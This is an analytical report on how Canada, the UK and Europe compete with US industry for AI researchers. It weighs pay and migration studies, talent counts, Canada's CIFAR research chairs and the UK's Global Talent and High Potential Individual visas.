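# How Canada, the United Kingdom and Europe compete with US industry for AI researchers

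## Why AI researchers move to US companies, and how the moves are counted

Brain drain is a lasting net loss of highly trained people from one country to others. In artificial intelligence, the worry is mostly about losing researchers to US companies. Universities in Canada, the United Kingdom and continental Europe train many AI researchers, and a small number of US technology companies hire a good share of them. Since 2017, governments in these places have tried to keep their researchers and attract others. Canada has relied mainly on funded research posts, the UK on visas, and France and the European Union on grants for researchers who move.

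It is less clear than the policies suggest that there is a brain drain to stop, partly because the term covers three different losses. A researcher may emigrate, as when someone with a Montreal doctorate takes a job in California. A researcher may stay at home but join a US-owned lab, such as Google's DeepMind in London, in which case Britain keeps a resident and taxpayer but a US company directs the work. Or a researcher may leave a university for a company of any nationality, anywhere, and students lose a supervisor even if the researcher stays in the country. Some careers don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, for example, took a part-time post at Google in 2013. People often cite figures on one loss as evidence of another, so it matters which loss each study measures.

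### Pay, computing power and colleagues

The best pay data come from the United States. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) matched academic authors to US Census Bureau employment records and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. In 2001 the top-earning 1% of those in industry made about $595,000 a year, and the top 1% in universities made about $301,000. By 2021 the figures were $1.94 million and $392,000, in 2015 dollars, and the gap had grown from roughly $294,000 to $1.5 million.

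More typically, AI researchers who left universities for industry earned about 63% more than similar researchers who moved between universities. Among scientists in all fields, the difference was 23%. The top figures above probably understate the gap, because they omit unexercised stock options and capital gains and end before ChatGPT set off the latest round of bidding for researchers.

Computing power is the second attraction, but the evidence for it is less direct. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which improves as developers add data and hardware. After that year the share of university AI researchers under 40 who left for large, long-established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8% a year, while the share who left for other companies stayed flat. Akcigit and colleagues link the shift to the data and machines that only big firms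 had. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but big firms can also pay more, and it is unclear from the study how many researchers would have left for the computing power alone.

The pull of colleagues is even harder to isolate. When Hinton joined Google, two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, went with him. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) provides better evidence that personal contact matters. It tracks about 150,000 computer scientists around the world by matching conference papers to online career profiles. Students and postdocs whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference became about one percentage point more likely to join one of its smaller corporate sponsors within a year. Firms that sponsored the conference only in the year before or after had no such gain, which suggests that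 meeting recruiters in person caused the increase.

That study mainly tested whether companies recruit people because they publish, or whether people who want company jobs publish more. It used submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which makes every submission public with its referees' scores, including the rejected ones. Papers with middling scores may be accepted or rejected. The study compared accepted and rejected authors among some 18,000 people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020. It weighted the rejected group to match the accepted group on referee scores, education, job history and other traits. In a simple version of the method, a rejected author with an estimated 80% chance of acceptance counts four times (0.8 divided by 0.2), and one with a 20% chance counts a quarter.

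Having a paper accepted raised the chance of joining one of six large US firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. The study summarizes the effect as 2 to 6 points. For students and postdocs it reached 9.4 points by the third year, while for people already in academic jobs it was about 2. Accepted papers still had slightly higher average scores after weighting, so some of the effect may reflect better work. Even so, the result suggests strong demand from the companies, especially for people who are not yet professors. A scheme that rewards only professors would therefore reach many of these researchers too late.

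Five years after a move to one of the six firms, researchers published about 57% fewer papers a year relative to those who had taken tenure-track university posts. Scaling this up, Miserocchi and colleagues estimate a loss of about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers a year. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure and advise caution, because it is too high if people publish more just before a move in order to get hired, and too low if those who moved would have increased their output faster anyway. A loss of papers also does not necessarily mean an equal loss of discoveries. People who joined the top firms became more likely to write highly cited AI papers, and Akcigit and colleagues, who found a similar fall in publishing, also found that patents per researcher rose more than sixfold.

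Both studies measure moves out of universities, not emigration. The census records cover only US employers. The worldwide sample includes Canada, Germany and the UK, each with 3% to 6% of the researchers, but it doesn't distinguish a job at Google in Zurich from one at Google in California. The studies explain why a researcher in Toronto or Paris might want to leave, but they don't show how many do.

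### The push out of the United States since 2025

US policy has recently worked against these attractions. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), a study by the Berlin think tank Interface, lists the main changes. In September 2025 the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee on H-1B visas, the main route by which US employers sponsor skilled foreign workers. It proposed fixed limits on how long foreign students may stay, which would cut off the programme that lets them work for up to 36 months after their studies. It also cut billions of dollars from non-defence science. In a year, arrivals of Indian students fell by 46% and arrivals of Chinese students by 26%. In October 2026 The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) still reported that the administration had made it harder for companies to hire researchers from abroad.

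So far the effect seems stronger on researchers who have not yet moved to the US than on those already there. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Chinese-origin AI researchers in the US had mostly stayed, while limited data suggested that fewer new ones were arriving. If the same is true of other nationalities, Canada and Europe have more opportunity to recruit students and young researchers choosing a first destination than researchers already in the US.

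Catherine Schneider, who co-wrote the Interface study, told Science Business in *More tech workers are now moving from the US to Europe* that she had spoken to tech workers who wanted transfers from their employers' US offices to European ones. Migration statistics would record such a transfer as a European gain, even though the researcher would still work for the same US company.

### Counting conference authors

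The best-known counts of AI researchers start from the author lists of NeurIPS, the field's most prestigious conference. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from MacroPolo, a think tank within Chicago's Paulson Institute, treated researchers with accepted papers as roughly the top 20% of the field. For the 2019 and 2022 conferences, it recorded where each person earned a first degree, as a stand-in for nationality, and where they worked at the time.

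Hemmadi (2024) reported in *Canada may be losing ground in AI research race, analysis suggests* that, among the researchers MacroPolo called the most elite, the share working in Canada fell from 10% to 3%, a result that caused alarm in Canada. MacroPolo's tracker labels this group as about the top 2%. Hemmadi describes it as researchers whose papers the conference chose for oral presentation, a small minority of those accepted. An earlier study by MacroPolo (2019) used the same criterion for the 2018 conference, found 113 such researchers, and called them the top 1%, so the criterion seems to have stayed the same even though the label changed.

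Emigration is only one possible explanation for the fall in Canada's share of the elite group from 10% to 3%. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022, so a country needed 87% more accepted papers to keep the same share of the total. China's share of the elite group rose from almost nothing to 12%, and Hemmadi notes that changes in Chinese participation may explain some of that rise. The US share also fell, from 65% to 57%, so the US did not simply gain what Canada lost. Canada remained a small net importer on this measure, with 3% of the group working there and 2% having taken their first degrees there.

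The more worrying numbers concern elite researchers who did their graduate studies in Canada, because they show actual emigration. In 2019, half of these researchers had stayed in Canada and a quarter had gone to the US. In 2022, 37.5% had stayed and 43.8% had gone to the US. But the group is tiny. The 2022 percentages are consistent with six and seven people out of sixteen, in which case one person's decision would change the result by about six points. The figures give the Canadian government reason for concern, but they are weak evidence of a trend.

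Europe looked better in the same data. MacroPolo found that the UK and continental Europe had slightly improved as places for top researchers to work. Researchers in general were also moving less, with 42% working outside their home country in 2022, down 13 points from 2019. MacroPolo's *Regional Dives* added that Germany and France had become notably better at keeping their own researchers. It also covered employers, which few counts do. Outside universities, most of Europe's top AI researchers worked in the European offices of American companies, including DeepMind in London and Google's lab in Zurich. The samples for single countries are small, but this is the clearest sign of a loss that ordinary migration figures miss, because a count by country of workplace credits DeepMind's London scientists to Britain.

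MacroPolo has since closed, but its former director, Damien Ma, has continued the work. In September 2026 he and Binyi Yang published the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which describes Europe as faltering. Between 2022 and 2025 the share of top researchers working in China rose from 27.1% to 40.6%, while the US share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reported that ETH Zurich and Oxford had dropped out of the top institutions.

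The Economist did its own count of researchers presenting at the 2025 conference and found that half had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. City AM presented this as British decline, but the article gives no figure for how many researchers Britain had or lost. Because China is adding its own graduates to the field, Britain's share could fall even if no researchers left London.

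MacroPolo's archive address also has figures for 2024, but they are best left out until someone establishes where they came from. The site first carried a notice that the think tank was closing and would publish no new work. It now hosts *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, whose publisher calls itself an independent research platform and does not mention the Paulson Institute, and a "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker*. Version 3.0 reports that 38% of researchers at the 2024 conference took first degrees in China and that only 11% of those still work there. People who both took first degrees in China and work there would then make up about 4% of all the researchers. Carnegie's figures for everyone working in China are 27% in 2022 and 41% in 2025, and a dip of that size between those years is not plausible.

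### Counting online profiles

Conference lists leave out everyone who does not publish, which now includes many people at the leading companies. The alternative is to count professional profiles like those on LinkedIn. Interface used data from Revelio Labs, which collects such profiles, and identified about 1.6 million people in AI worldwide. A language model then sorted them into three tiers: people with an interest in AI, software and data professionals, and AI researchers and engineers, whose jobs involve developing, applying or researching deep learning.

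In the last and narrowest tier, Germany's count rose by 65% to more than 17,000, according to Science Business, while the Netherlands' rose by 87% and Italy's by 117%. France's fell by 45%. The two snapshots were taken seventeen months apart, in April 2024 and September 2025, though the changes are usually quoted as covering one year. At a steady rate, Germany's count grew by about 42% a year and France's fell by about 34% a year.

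These figures also show changes in the number of people present, which can have causes other than migration. Germany's total rises when a foreign engineer arrives, but also when a student in Munich graduates or a programmer in Berlin takes a deep learning job. Home-trained people made up 49.8% of Germany's AI workforce across all tiers in 2025, up from 46% in 2024, which means much of the growth across all tiers must have come from inside the country.

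The headline claim of a reversed brain drain rests on other data. Interface writes that more AI workers now move from the US to Europe than the other way. Science Business traces this finding to separate Revelio research on tech workers in general, with no special focus on AI, and calls the margin very small. Its account is more specific and probably right. It also reports that moves slowed in both directions, but that moves to the US slowed more. Net flow, which is arrivals minus departures, can therefore turn in Europe's favour even while fewer people arrive from the US. None of these data can yet reflect the H-1B fee, which the US administration announced in the same month as Interface's second snapshot.

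*Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026), by the consultancy BCG, reports different results. It follows people who change countries, with data to the end of 2025, and measures each country's share of all arrivals. The shares of Canada and the UK have fallen year after year. France, the main loser in Interface's figures, gained 0.2 percentage points in AI.

The two results can both be true because they measure different things. BCG counts as AI talent anyone with a degree who lists at least one skill from a set that includes data science and Apache Hadoop, a tool for handling large datasets. Most such people would fall outside Interface's top tier. Interface also counts the specialists a country has, while BCG measures the share of the world's movers it received. That share can rise even when fewer people arrive, because the total number of AI movers fell by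 43,000 to 315,000. If a country's share rose from 4% to 4.2%, for example, its arrivals would still have dropped from about 14,300 to 13,200.

Better raw data would not settle this, since both organisations have used data from the same supplier. A BCG partner wrote in the Center for Global Development's *Global Talent Mobility in 2025* that the tracker's previous edition used Revelio data. That edition, which ran to August 2025, showed AI mobility rising strongly and the US widening its lead. The next showed AI mobility down 12% and the US no longer pulling ahead. BCG had revised its method in between and says the editions are not comparable. The post also says that rapid growth in the number of people listing AI skills makes it hard to compare years, which is a serious problem for a count that depends on listed skills.

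### How a classifier can distort a small group

Interface's narrower definition avoids that problem, but its language model sorted only 80% of profiles correctly in a test on 100 that people had classified by hand. With so few test cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. Interface considers the totals robust despite errors on individuals. For a small category, that depends on whether the number of profiles wrongly included is close to the number wrongly left out.

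In an invented example, a country has 1,000 profiles, of which 100 belong to AI researchers. The classifier labels 80% of each group correctly. It finds 80 of the researchers but also wrongly adds 180 of the 900 other people, so it reports 260 researchers. The table shows what a second count could produce if the total stays at 1,000 profiles.

| Second count | Real researchers | Found | Wrongly added | Reported | Reported change |
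|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% more researchers, same error rates | 165 | 132 | 167 | 299 | +15% |
| No change, but 30% of others wrongly added | 100 | 80 | 270 | 350 | +35% |
| No change, but 10% of others wrongly added | 100 | 80 | 90 | 170 | −35% |

The reported change is accurate only if the error rates stay the same and the number of other profiles grows at the same rate as the number of researchers. If the number of researchers grows faster, constant error rates hide most of the growth. If the error rates change, perhaps because ordinary programmers start using deep learning terms to describe their work, the count can rise or fall sharply even when nobody moves. The example is deliberately extreme, and in practice a classifier may miss about as many researchers as it wrongly adds, which leaves the total close to correct.

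A drift common to all countries would move the German and French figures in the same direction, so it cannot explain why Germany's rose sharply while France's fell. The French fall would have to come from something specific to France, either a real decline or a change in how profiles there were collected or worded. French visa statistics also show a decline, but one far smaller than 45%. Some decline in France is therefore believable, but these data cannot establish that the country lost nearly half its AI researchers and engineers in seventeen months.

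## Canada: research chairs and national institutes

Canada competes for AI researchers mainly by helping universities pay for professors, in the hope that leading academics will attract students and companies. The idea owes much to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, who all worked in Canada long before the government had an AI strategy.

### Hinton, Bengio and Sutton

Hinton, who is British, left Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh for the University of Toronto in 1987. He objected to the military funding behind much American AI research, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit that supports long-term research, helped provide a post with little teaching. From 2013, after Google bought the company he had founded with two students, he split his time between Google and Toronto. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI,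 and shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. He is now an emeritus professor at Toronto. The two students left Canada, and one of them, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI in San Francisco.

Bengio was born in Paris, grew up in Montreal and joined the Université de Montréal in 1993 after research posts in the United States. He is still a professor in Montreal and has never taken a full-time job at a large technology company. The lab he started grew into Mila, now one of Canada's three national AI institutes. In 2016 he helped found Element AI, a Montreal start-up that the California company ServiceNow agreed to buy four years later. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is developing AI systems meant to be safe by design. *Mila’s Hugo Larochelle says academia can do what industry won’t* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that Larochelle, a former doctoral student of Bengio's,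 became Mila's scientific director in September 2025 after nearly a decade at Google.

Sutton, an American, joined the University of Alberta in 2003 after working at AT&T's research laboratory. In 2017 DeepMind opened an office in Edmonton, its first research office outside the UK. Sutton led it with two Alberta colleagues, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, and all three kept their professorships. They stayed at the university after DeepMind closed the office in 2023, during job cuts at its parent company, Alphabet.

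Neither Hinton nor Sutton had to give up a university post to work part-time for a company, which suggests that such arrangements can help a country keep researchers. Edmonton's experience also shows the risk of relying on a US-owned lab, which a head office elsewhere can close. But famous researchers can negotiate terms that most others cannot. All three had also settled in Canada by 2003, so their staying is weak evidence that the policies introduced in 2017 work.

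### How a chair works

In its March 2017 budget, the federal government committed C$125 million to the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy and asked CIFAR to run it. The money supported three institutes that work closely with nearby universities: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. The federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), evaluated this first phase. According to ISED (2022), the government intended 69% of the money, or C$86.5 million, for a new programme of research posts, the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs.

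An institute nominates a researcher for a chair, and CIFAR approves the choice. The award lasts five years and is renewable. It can pay for graduate students, a supplement to the professor's salary, small equipment, and costs such as travel and publication. At one institute, 42% of spending between January 2019 and March 2021 went to students and 40% to salary supplements.

In May 2026 CIFAR committed C$24 million to 42 professors, a modest sum of about C$114,000 a year each (Hemmadi, 2026, *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors*). If the holders divide it as that institute did, about C$46,000 a year will go to each professor's own pay. This could matter against an offer from another university, but it does very little to close the gap of about US$1.5 million a year that Akcigit and colleagues found between the top earners in US industry and in US universities.

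Chairs may also work for companies, and ISED's interviewees named this as one reason researchers accept the posts. CIFAR's list of chairs gives company affiliations for Roger Grosse (Anthropic), Sanja Fidler (Nvidia) and Doina Precup (DeepMind), among others. Some entries are out of date; Marc Bellemare's still includes Google Brain, which he left to co-found a start-up. But the list shows that a chair can keep someone living and teaching in Canada while a US company directs part of their work. The programme can therefore prevent emigration without preventing the other losses that people call brain drain.

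In 2021 the government renewed the strategy with C$443.8 million over ten years and gave more weight to business. CIFAR received C$162.2 million, about 37% of the total, to attract and keep academics. C$125 million went to industry groups to turn AI research into products, C$60 million to the institutes to work with companies, and C$40 million to computing for researchers. Most of the rest supported CIFAR's wider research programmes.

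### What the evaluations found

By March 2021, 105 chairs were active, and ISED classed 55 as recruited and 50 as retained. The number of students and postdocs working under institute members had nearly tripled in three years, to 1,431. Interviewees spoke of a reverse brain drain, with Canadians returning from abroad. But ISED cautioned that many interviewees ran the programme or benefited from it, which may have made their answers too positive.

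The same evaluation cites a ranking of countries by net flow of LinkedIn members with AI skills, in which Canada rose 20 places to fourth between 2015 and 2019. The chairs can explain little of this rise, because it began before the strategy existed and CIFAR had appointed only 43 chairs by March 2019.

ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (January 2025) covers the strategy's second phase. It reports 129 chairs in 2023–24, close to the target of 135 by March 2026. ISED surveyed 120 chairs, and 72 replied. Of those, 61% (about 44 people) had considered a similar position abroad, and 42% (about 30) said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money. These headcounts assume that all 72 answered both questions.

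The survey cannot show what share of researchers Canada would have lost without the programme. It covered only people who had accepted a chair and were receiving the money, so it missed anyone who had turned one down. Respondents also had an interest in the programme's survival, and those who had considered other jobs had not necessarily been offered them. The question was about similar positions at institutions, so the answers are little help in judging how strongly companies attracted researchers.

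The 42% figure concerns research projects, and a project can fall through without its leader leaving the country. Most chairs have other support. In the survey for the 2022 evaluation, 43 of 51 also held grants from the main federal research councils. In that survey, 75% had considered a post abroad, compared with 61% in the later one. The drop is not good evidence that foreign jobs have become less attractive, because both surveys had few respondents and the respondents were different people each time.

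A stronger test would compare chairs with similar researchers whom the institutes nominated but CIFAR turned down, and see which group left more often. Miserocchi and colleagues made a similar comparison using accepted and rejected conference papers. This test would work only if CIFAR turns down enough nominees, and neither survey included rejected nominees.

According to the government's 2026 strategy, the programme has funded over 150 researchers in total. In May 2026, 143 researchers held chairs. These figures suggest that few have left the programme, but "over 150" is too imprecise to calculate a departure rate, so even a simple count of departures would help.

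The number of chairs also grew while Canada's share of MacroPolo's elite group fell from 10% to 3%. ISED explains the fall by saying that other countries' research capacity grew faster than Canada's. This is plausible, but it does not show that the chairs slowed the fall.

The strategy did less well at providing computing power, which helps draw researchers to large companies. Interviewees told ISED that access to computing helps the institutes attract people, but most parts of the C$40 million computing project ran one to two years late. The organisation in charge spent nothing on it in 2022–23 and about C$1.2 million the next year. Meanwhile, large language models were increasing demand for specialised chips. In 2024 the government announced a further C$2 billion for computing, and ISED's interviewees wanted it to learn from the earlier delays.

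### The dispute over renewal

By mid-2025 the chairs' funding was running out. In July CIFAR and the three institutes wrote to the government that they would have no means of recruiting after March 2026. They asked for C$186 million for the chairs as part of a C$434 million request that also covered start-ups and commercialization, according to the Canadian Press, which obtained the letter through an access-to-information request.

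The letter warned that chairs had already left for Elon Musk's company xAI and for two universities, ETH Zurich and MIT. Canada therefore competes with foreign universities as well as US industry, and a salary supplement and money for students may be enough to help it compete with the universities. The letter also listed Hinton among the chairs, although CIFAR's current list does not include him.

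The federal budget that autumn left out the request. It did include up to C$1.7 billion to recruit leading researchers from abroad, even as Canada's main AI programme was winding down. The institutes argued that delay was harmful because academics start looking for jobs nine to twelve months ahead.

In May 2026 CIFAR allocated the last of its C$162.2 million, bringing the total to 143 chairs. It renewed the chairs held by Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, and its new appointees included two researchers from New York University. The shortage threatened new appointments first. Elissa Strome, who runs the strategy at CIFAR, told Hemmadi that every current chair had funding until at least March 2027 and that there would be no gap if the government extended the programme within the fiscal year.

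The government replied on 4 June 2026 with a new strategy, "AI for All". ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* sets out a plan to increase the chairs from 130 to nearly 200, but the starting figure was already out of date. University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* starts from 143, which makes the increase fewer than 60 posts, while McLauchlan's (2026) *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* puts it at roughly 70. The strategy gives no budget for the chairs. At the average award of May 2026, 200 chairs would cost about C$114 million for one five-year term.

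The government also promised to expand the Global Talent Stream, which helps employers get work permits for skilled foreigners quickly, and to align its permanent residency rules so that recruits can stay. The timing is good because the US fee on new H-1B visas makes it more expensive for US employers to hire from abroad. But faster permits mostly help to attract people from other countries, and don't give Canadian graduates a reason to choose Toronto over California.

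The next federal budget, on 5 November 2026, favoured commercially oriented research and strategic industries, without comparable new money for basic research, according to Bains's *Budget 2026* (2026), an analysis for the campaign group Evidence for Democracy. NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada’s technology* (2026) reported a proposal to back 500 megawatts of domestic computing capacity. The figure of "nearly 200 chairs" is best treated as a plan until CIFAR makes the new appointments.

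### Graduates, start-ups and patents

Even if the chairs work as intended, Canada may be paying for professors while other countries gain their students and the companies that grow out of their research. Hinton's career is an early example. The government and the institutes themselves support this objection, but the evidence for it is patchy because the programme measures what happens inside universities much better than what happens afterwards.

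Chairs supervised 310 graduates in 2023–24, almost double the target of 160. ISED does not report where these people went to work, so the programme could meet this target even if most of them emigrated. The closest evidence is MacroPolo's tiny sample of elite researchers who did graduate study in Canada, most of whom had left by 2022. The gap in the data matters because large US firms recruit heavily among students and postdocs, and a chair helps fund these people only until they finish their studies.

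In the 2026 strategy, ISED writes that nearly 70% of Canadian-led start-ups end up with headquarters outside the country. It gives no source, and "Canadian-led" could include companies that Canadians founded after moving to California, so the figure is not necessarily the share of Canadian companies that left.

Investment data are more reliable but less direct evidence. According to the 2025 evaluation, 62% of venture capital investment in 2022–23 was foreign. Foreign investment can help a company grow in Canada, but it can also put pressure on the company to move closer to investors and customers. Of the chairs surveyed, 19% said their research had led to new companies, 18 in total, but ISED does not report how many stayed in Canada.

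About 23% of the surveyed chairs had been granted patents, and 68% of the intellectual property from chairs' research was successfully filed in foreign jurisdictions. These foreign filings are weak evidence that Canada is losing the intellectual property, because a Canadian owner who wants protection in the US has to file there. Ownership matters more, but the evaluation gives no figure for who owns the chairs' patents. It does report that US companies dominate acquisitions of Canadian AI intellectual property.

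The institutes accept much of the objection. In their 2025 letter they argued that the government spends millions on researchers but gives them too little help when they leave the lab to start a company, so both the people and their inventions go abroad. On this view, though, Canada should keep the chairs and add money for start-ups. Mila had a financial interest in the argument, and in January 2026 it launched the Venture Scientist Fund with the investment firm Inovia Capital. The fund aims to raise US$100 million for at least 55 start-ups, an average of at most about US$1.8 million each. That is enough to start a company, but a successful one would soon need much larger investors, many of which are American.

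The new strategy is meant to fill some of that gap, with C$130 million for the institutes' commercialization programmes and a C$500 million fund that can take stakes in growing Canadian AI companies. In November 2026 the government added the Canada Growth Incentive, which McIntyre (2026) described in *Tech CEOs and investors get big tax breaks in a Liberal budget* as an answer to a US programme that entrepreneurs had complained about. The Prime Minister has also argued that Canadian businesses' slow adoption of AI risks driving talent and start-ups abroad, and set a target of raising adoption from 12% to 60% by 2034. More customers at home would give start-ups a reason to stay, but all of these measures are too new to have produced results.

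Larochelle offers a different defence, based on the US-owned labs. He opened Google's AI lab in Montreal in 2016 and told Hemmadi that such labs had brought researchers to the city or kept them there, and that some later moved to local companies and universities. He left Google partly because it had become more reluctant to publish research. His other examples were Joelle Pineau, who went from Meta to the Toronto company Cohere, and Bellemare, whose start-up is in Montreal. Canada kept all three, although each had spent years working for a US company. However, Hemmadi notes that many other Canadian researchers have gone to Silicon Valley for the money, and that the AI boom has accelerated the trend.

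## The United Kingdom: visas and recruitment funds

Canada pays universities to keep AI professors, while the United Kingdom has relied more on admitting researchers from abroad. It has two visas for highly skilled people who have no employer to sponsor them, and since 2025 it has also provided money to recruit particular researchers and refund their fees. Neither visa is specific to AI, and neither helps to keep British citizens from leaving for California, since they already have the right to work in Britain.

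### The Global Talent visa

The Home Office opened the Global Talent visa in 2020 to leaders and potential leaders in academia or research, arts and culture, and digital technology. According to the government's guide, *Apply for the Global Talent visa*, anyone who has won a prize on an official list can apply directly. Everyone else first needs an endorsement from an approved body.

UKRI's *Getting a Global Talent visa to do research in the UK*, a guide from the country's main public research funder, lists four routes to an endorsement. Three are fast-track routes for people who have accepted a research job at an approved institution, have held a recognised fellowship in the past five years, or work on a grant from UKRI or another approved funder. The fourth is peer review of a CV and a letter of recommendation, and does not require a job offer.

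UKRI judges applications based on grants. For the other routes, the British Academy's *Global Talent Visa* explains that the judge depends on the applicant's subject: the Royal Academy of Engineering assesses engineers, the Royal Society assesses natural scientists and medical researchers, and the British Academy assesses people in the humanities and social sciences. Tech Nation, a network for start-ups, has long endorsed people in digital technology, which gives AI engineers outside universities a route to the visa.

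On the job-offer route, the university does most of the selecting. It must show that it advertised the post openly, or explain why it did not. It must also show that the candidate gave two references and that at least three people from research or innovation conducted the interview. Endorsement then usually takes about a week, according to the government's *Work in the UK as a researcher or academic leader*.

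Applicants have three months after endorsement to apply for the visa. The endorsement costs £561 and the visa £205, or £766 in all, plus a healthcare surcharge of £1,035 for each year of the visa. The visa lasts up to five years, and holders can renew it indefinitely if they have earned money in their field. They can apply to settle permanently after three or five years, depending on their field and how they applied. Their partners and children have to wait five years.

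That path is changing. *A Fairer Pathway to Settlement* (Home Office, 2026), published in November, confirmed that permanent residence would depend more on contribution and integration and less on length of residence. The government's original plan would have assessed a researcher's spouse separately. *How earned settlement will affect UK research* (Salmon, 2026) said that ministers had softened some of the harsher proposals, but that the new rules would still affect how attractive Britain is to overseas scientists. A researcher choosing between countries now cannot be sure of the three-year path.

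### The High Potential Individual visa

The High Potential Individual (HPI) visa, introduced in May 2022, is for recent graduates of leading foreign universities. According to the government's guide, *High Potential Individual (HPI) visa*, applicants need a degree awarded in the five years before they apply, from a university that was on the official list at the time of the award. UK universities do not count. The visa lasts two years, or three for people with a doctorate, and holders can take almost any job or work for themselves. They cannot extend it, and their time on it does not count towards settlement, so anyone who wants to stay must switch to another visa.

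The list comes from global university rankings. At first a university had to be in the top 50 of at least two of the three best-known rankings. Times Higher Education's *‘High potential individual’ visa to expand to more universities* reported complaints that this rule was arbitrary and that the original list had no universities in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. In November 2025 the government widened the list from 42 universities to the top 100 and limited the route to 8,000 applications a year, counted from 1 November. Immigration Advice Service's *UK Strengthens Its Position as a Global Hub for Highly Skilled Talent* reported that the number of entrants was expected to double from 2,000 to 4,000.

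The same government has become less generous to foreign graduates of British universities. According to Chambers' *New expansion of the High Potential Individual (HPI) visa*, from January 2027 those without a doctorate will get 18 months to work after graduating. A new master's graduate from a listed American university could therefore stay longer than one from Oxford. The rules may soon change again, since Electronic Immigration Network's *Budget unveils reforms to create Europe’s ‘most pro-business migration system’* reported expanded routes for overseas graduates in October 2026.

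### What a new PhD would pay

Suppose Maya, an American, has just finished a doctorate in machine learning at a listed US university and has no job offer in Britain. To apply for the HPI visa, she first pays £252 to Ecctis, the agency that checks foreign qualifications, to confirm her degree. She then applies online, pays the fee and three years of surcharge, and shows that she has had £1,270 in savings for at least 28 days. She doesn't need an English test because she is a US citizen. The decision usually takes three weeks.

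She could apply for the Global Talent visa through peer review immediately, but she would have to persuade experts, only months after finishing her studies, that she is a potential leader. She could instead find a postdoctoral post at an approved university and use the fast track. The table uses the rates in the government's mid-2026 guides.

| Cost to Maya | HPI, 3 years | Global Talent, 3 years | Global Talent, 5 years |
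|---|---|---|---|
| Degree check | £252 | none | none |
| Application | £880 | £766 | £766 |
| Healthcare surcharge | £3,105 | £3,105 | £5,175 |
| Total | £4,237 | £3,871 | £5,941 |

Over three years, the Global Talent visa costs £366 less than the HPI visa, and the time counts towards settlement. The HPI visa's main advantage is certainty, because Maya only has to meet a checklist. If she later switched to a Global Talent visa, she would pay again and her time towards settlement would start from zero.

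The surcharge makes up most of the bill, and each family member must pay it. A couple with two young children would pay about £21,200 upfront for five years on the Global Talent route, counting the lower surcharge for children. Times Higher Education's *UK to reimburse visa fees for AI and quantum researchers* (2026) cited research that found the visa was the most expensive of its kind among leading science nations. Such costs are trivial next to top industry salaries but could easily put off a postdoc with a family. In the US, by contrast, employers pay the new $100,000 H-1B fee.

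### Who uses the visas

The Home Office issued 6,655 Global Talent visas in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *UK talent visas stagnate as MAC review gets under way* (2026). Family members received 41% of them, leaving about 3,900 for main applicants. The total was about the same as in 2024 and 10% below the 2023 peak, although the number going to Americans had quadrupled since 2020. Fewer people receive the HPI visa. When the list grew, the latest available figures showed 2,145 grants in twelve months, according to Chambers, so the new limit of 8,000 was unlikely to be reached soon.

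None of these figures count AI researchers separately. A Global Talent holder in "academia or research" might be a historian, and one in "digital technology" might run a payments company. HPI holders qualify through their university, whatever they studied. The totals therefore can't show whether Britain is gaining AI researchers. BCG found that the UK's share of internationally mobile AI workers has fallen, which is only loosely consistent with the flat visa numbers.

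The best evidence on what Global Talent holders do after arriving comes from the Migration Advisory Committee, which advises the government. Its *Talent routes review* (2026), published in November and summarised in Electronic Immigration Network's *Migration Advisory Committee recommends abolishing Innovator Founder visa over poor business performance*, concluded that the Global Talent route was largely meeting its objectives. The committee estimated that holders who arrived in 2022/23 would each contribute about £420,000 more in taxes over their lifetimes than they cost in public spending.

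But between 8% and 21% of that year's main applicants earned less than £12,571 in their second year. The range is wide partly because some people had no recorded earnings, and the committee could not tell whether they had low incomes, had left Britain or had never come. This gap matters for judging retention, which would be better measured by following AI researchers from arrival and recording how many still worked in Britain after five years and for which employers.

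### Recruitment funds and fee refunds

The government began recruiting more actively in June 2025, when *UK Launches Global Talent Drive to Attract World-Leading Researchers and Innovators* announced a Global Talent Taskforce and a £54 million Global Talent Fund. The taskforce looks for promising researchers, entrepreneurs and investors abroad and helps them move to the UK. It reports directly to the Prime Minister and the Chancellor. In January 2026 the government doubled the taskforce's resources, brought in private headhunters and told it to start with AI (*Reeves tells Davos*). Neither announcement gave a target for the number of recruits.

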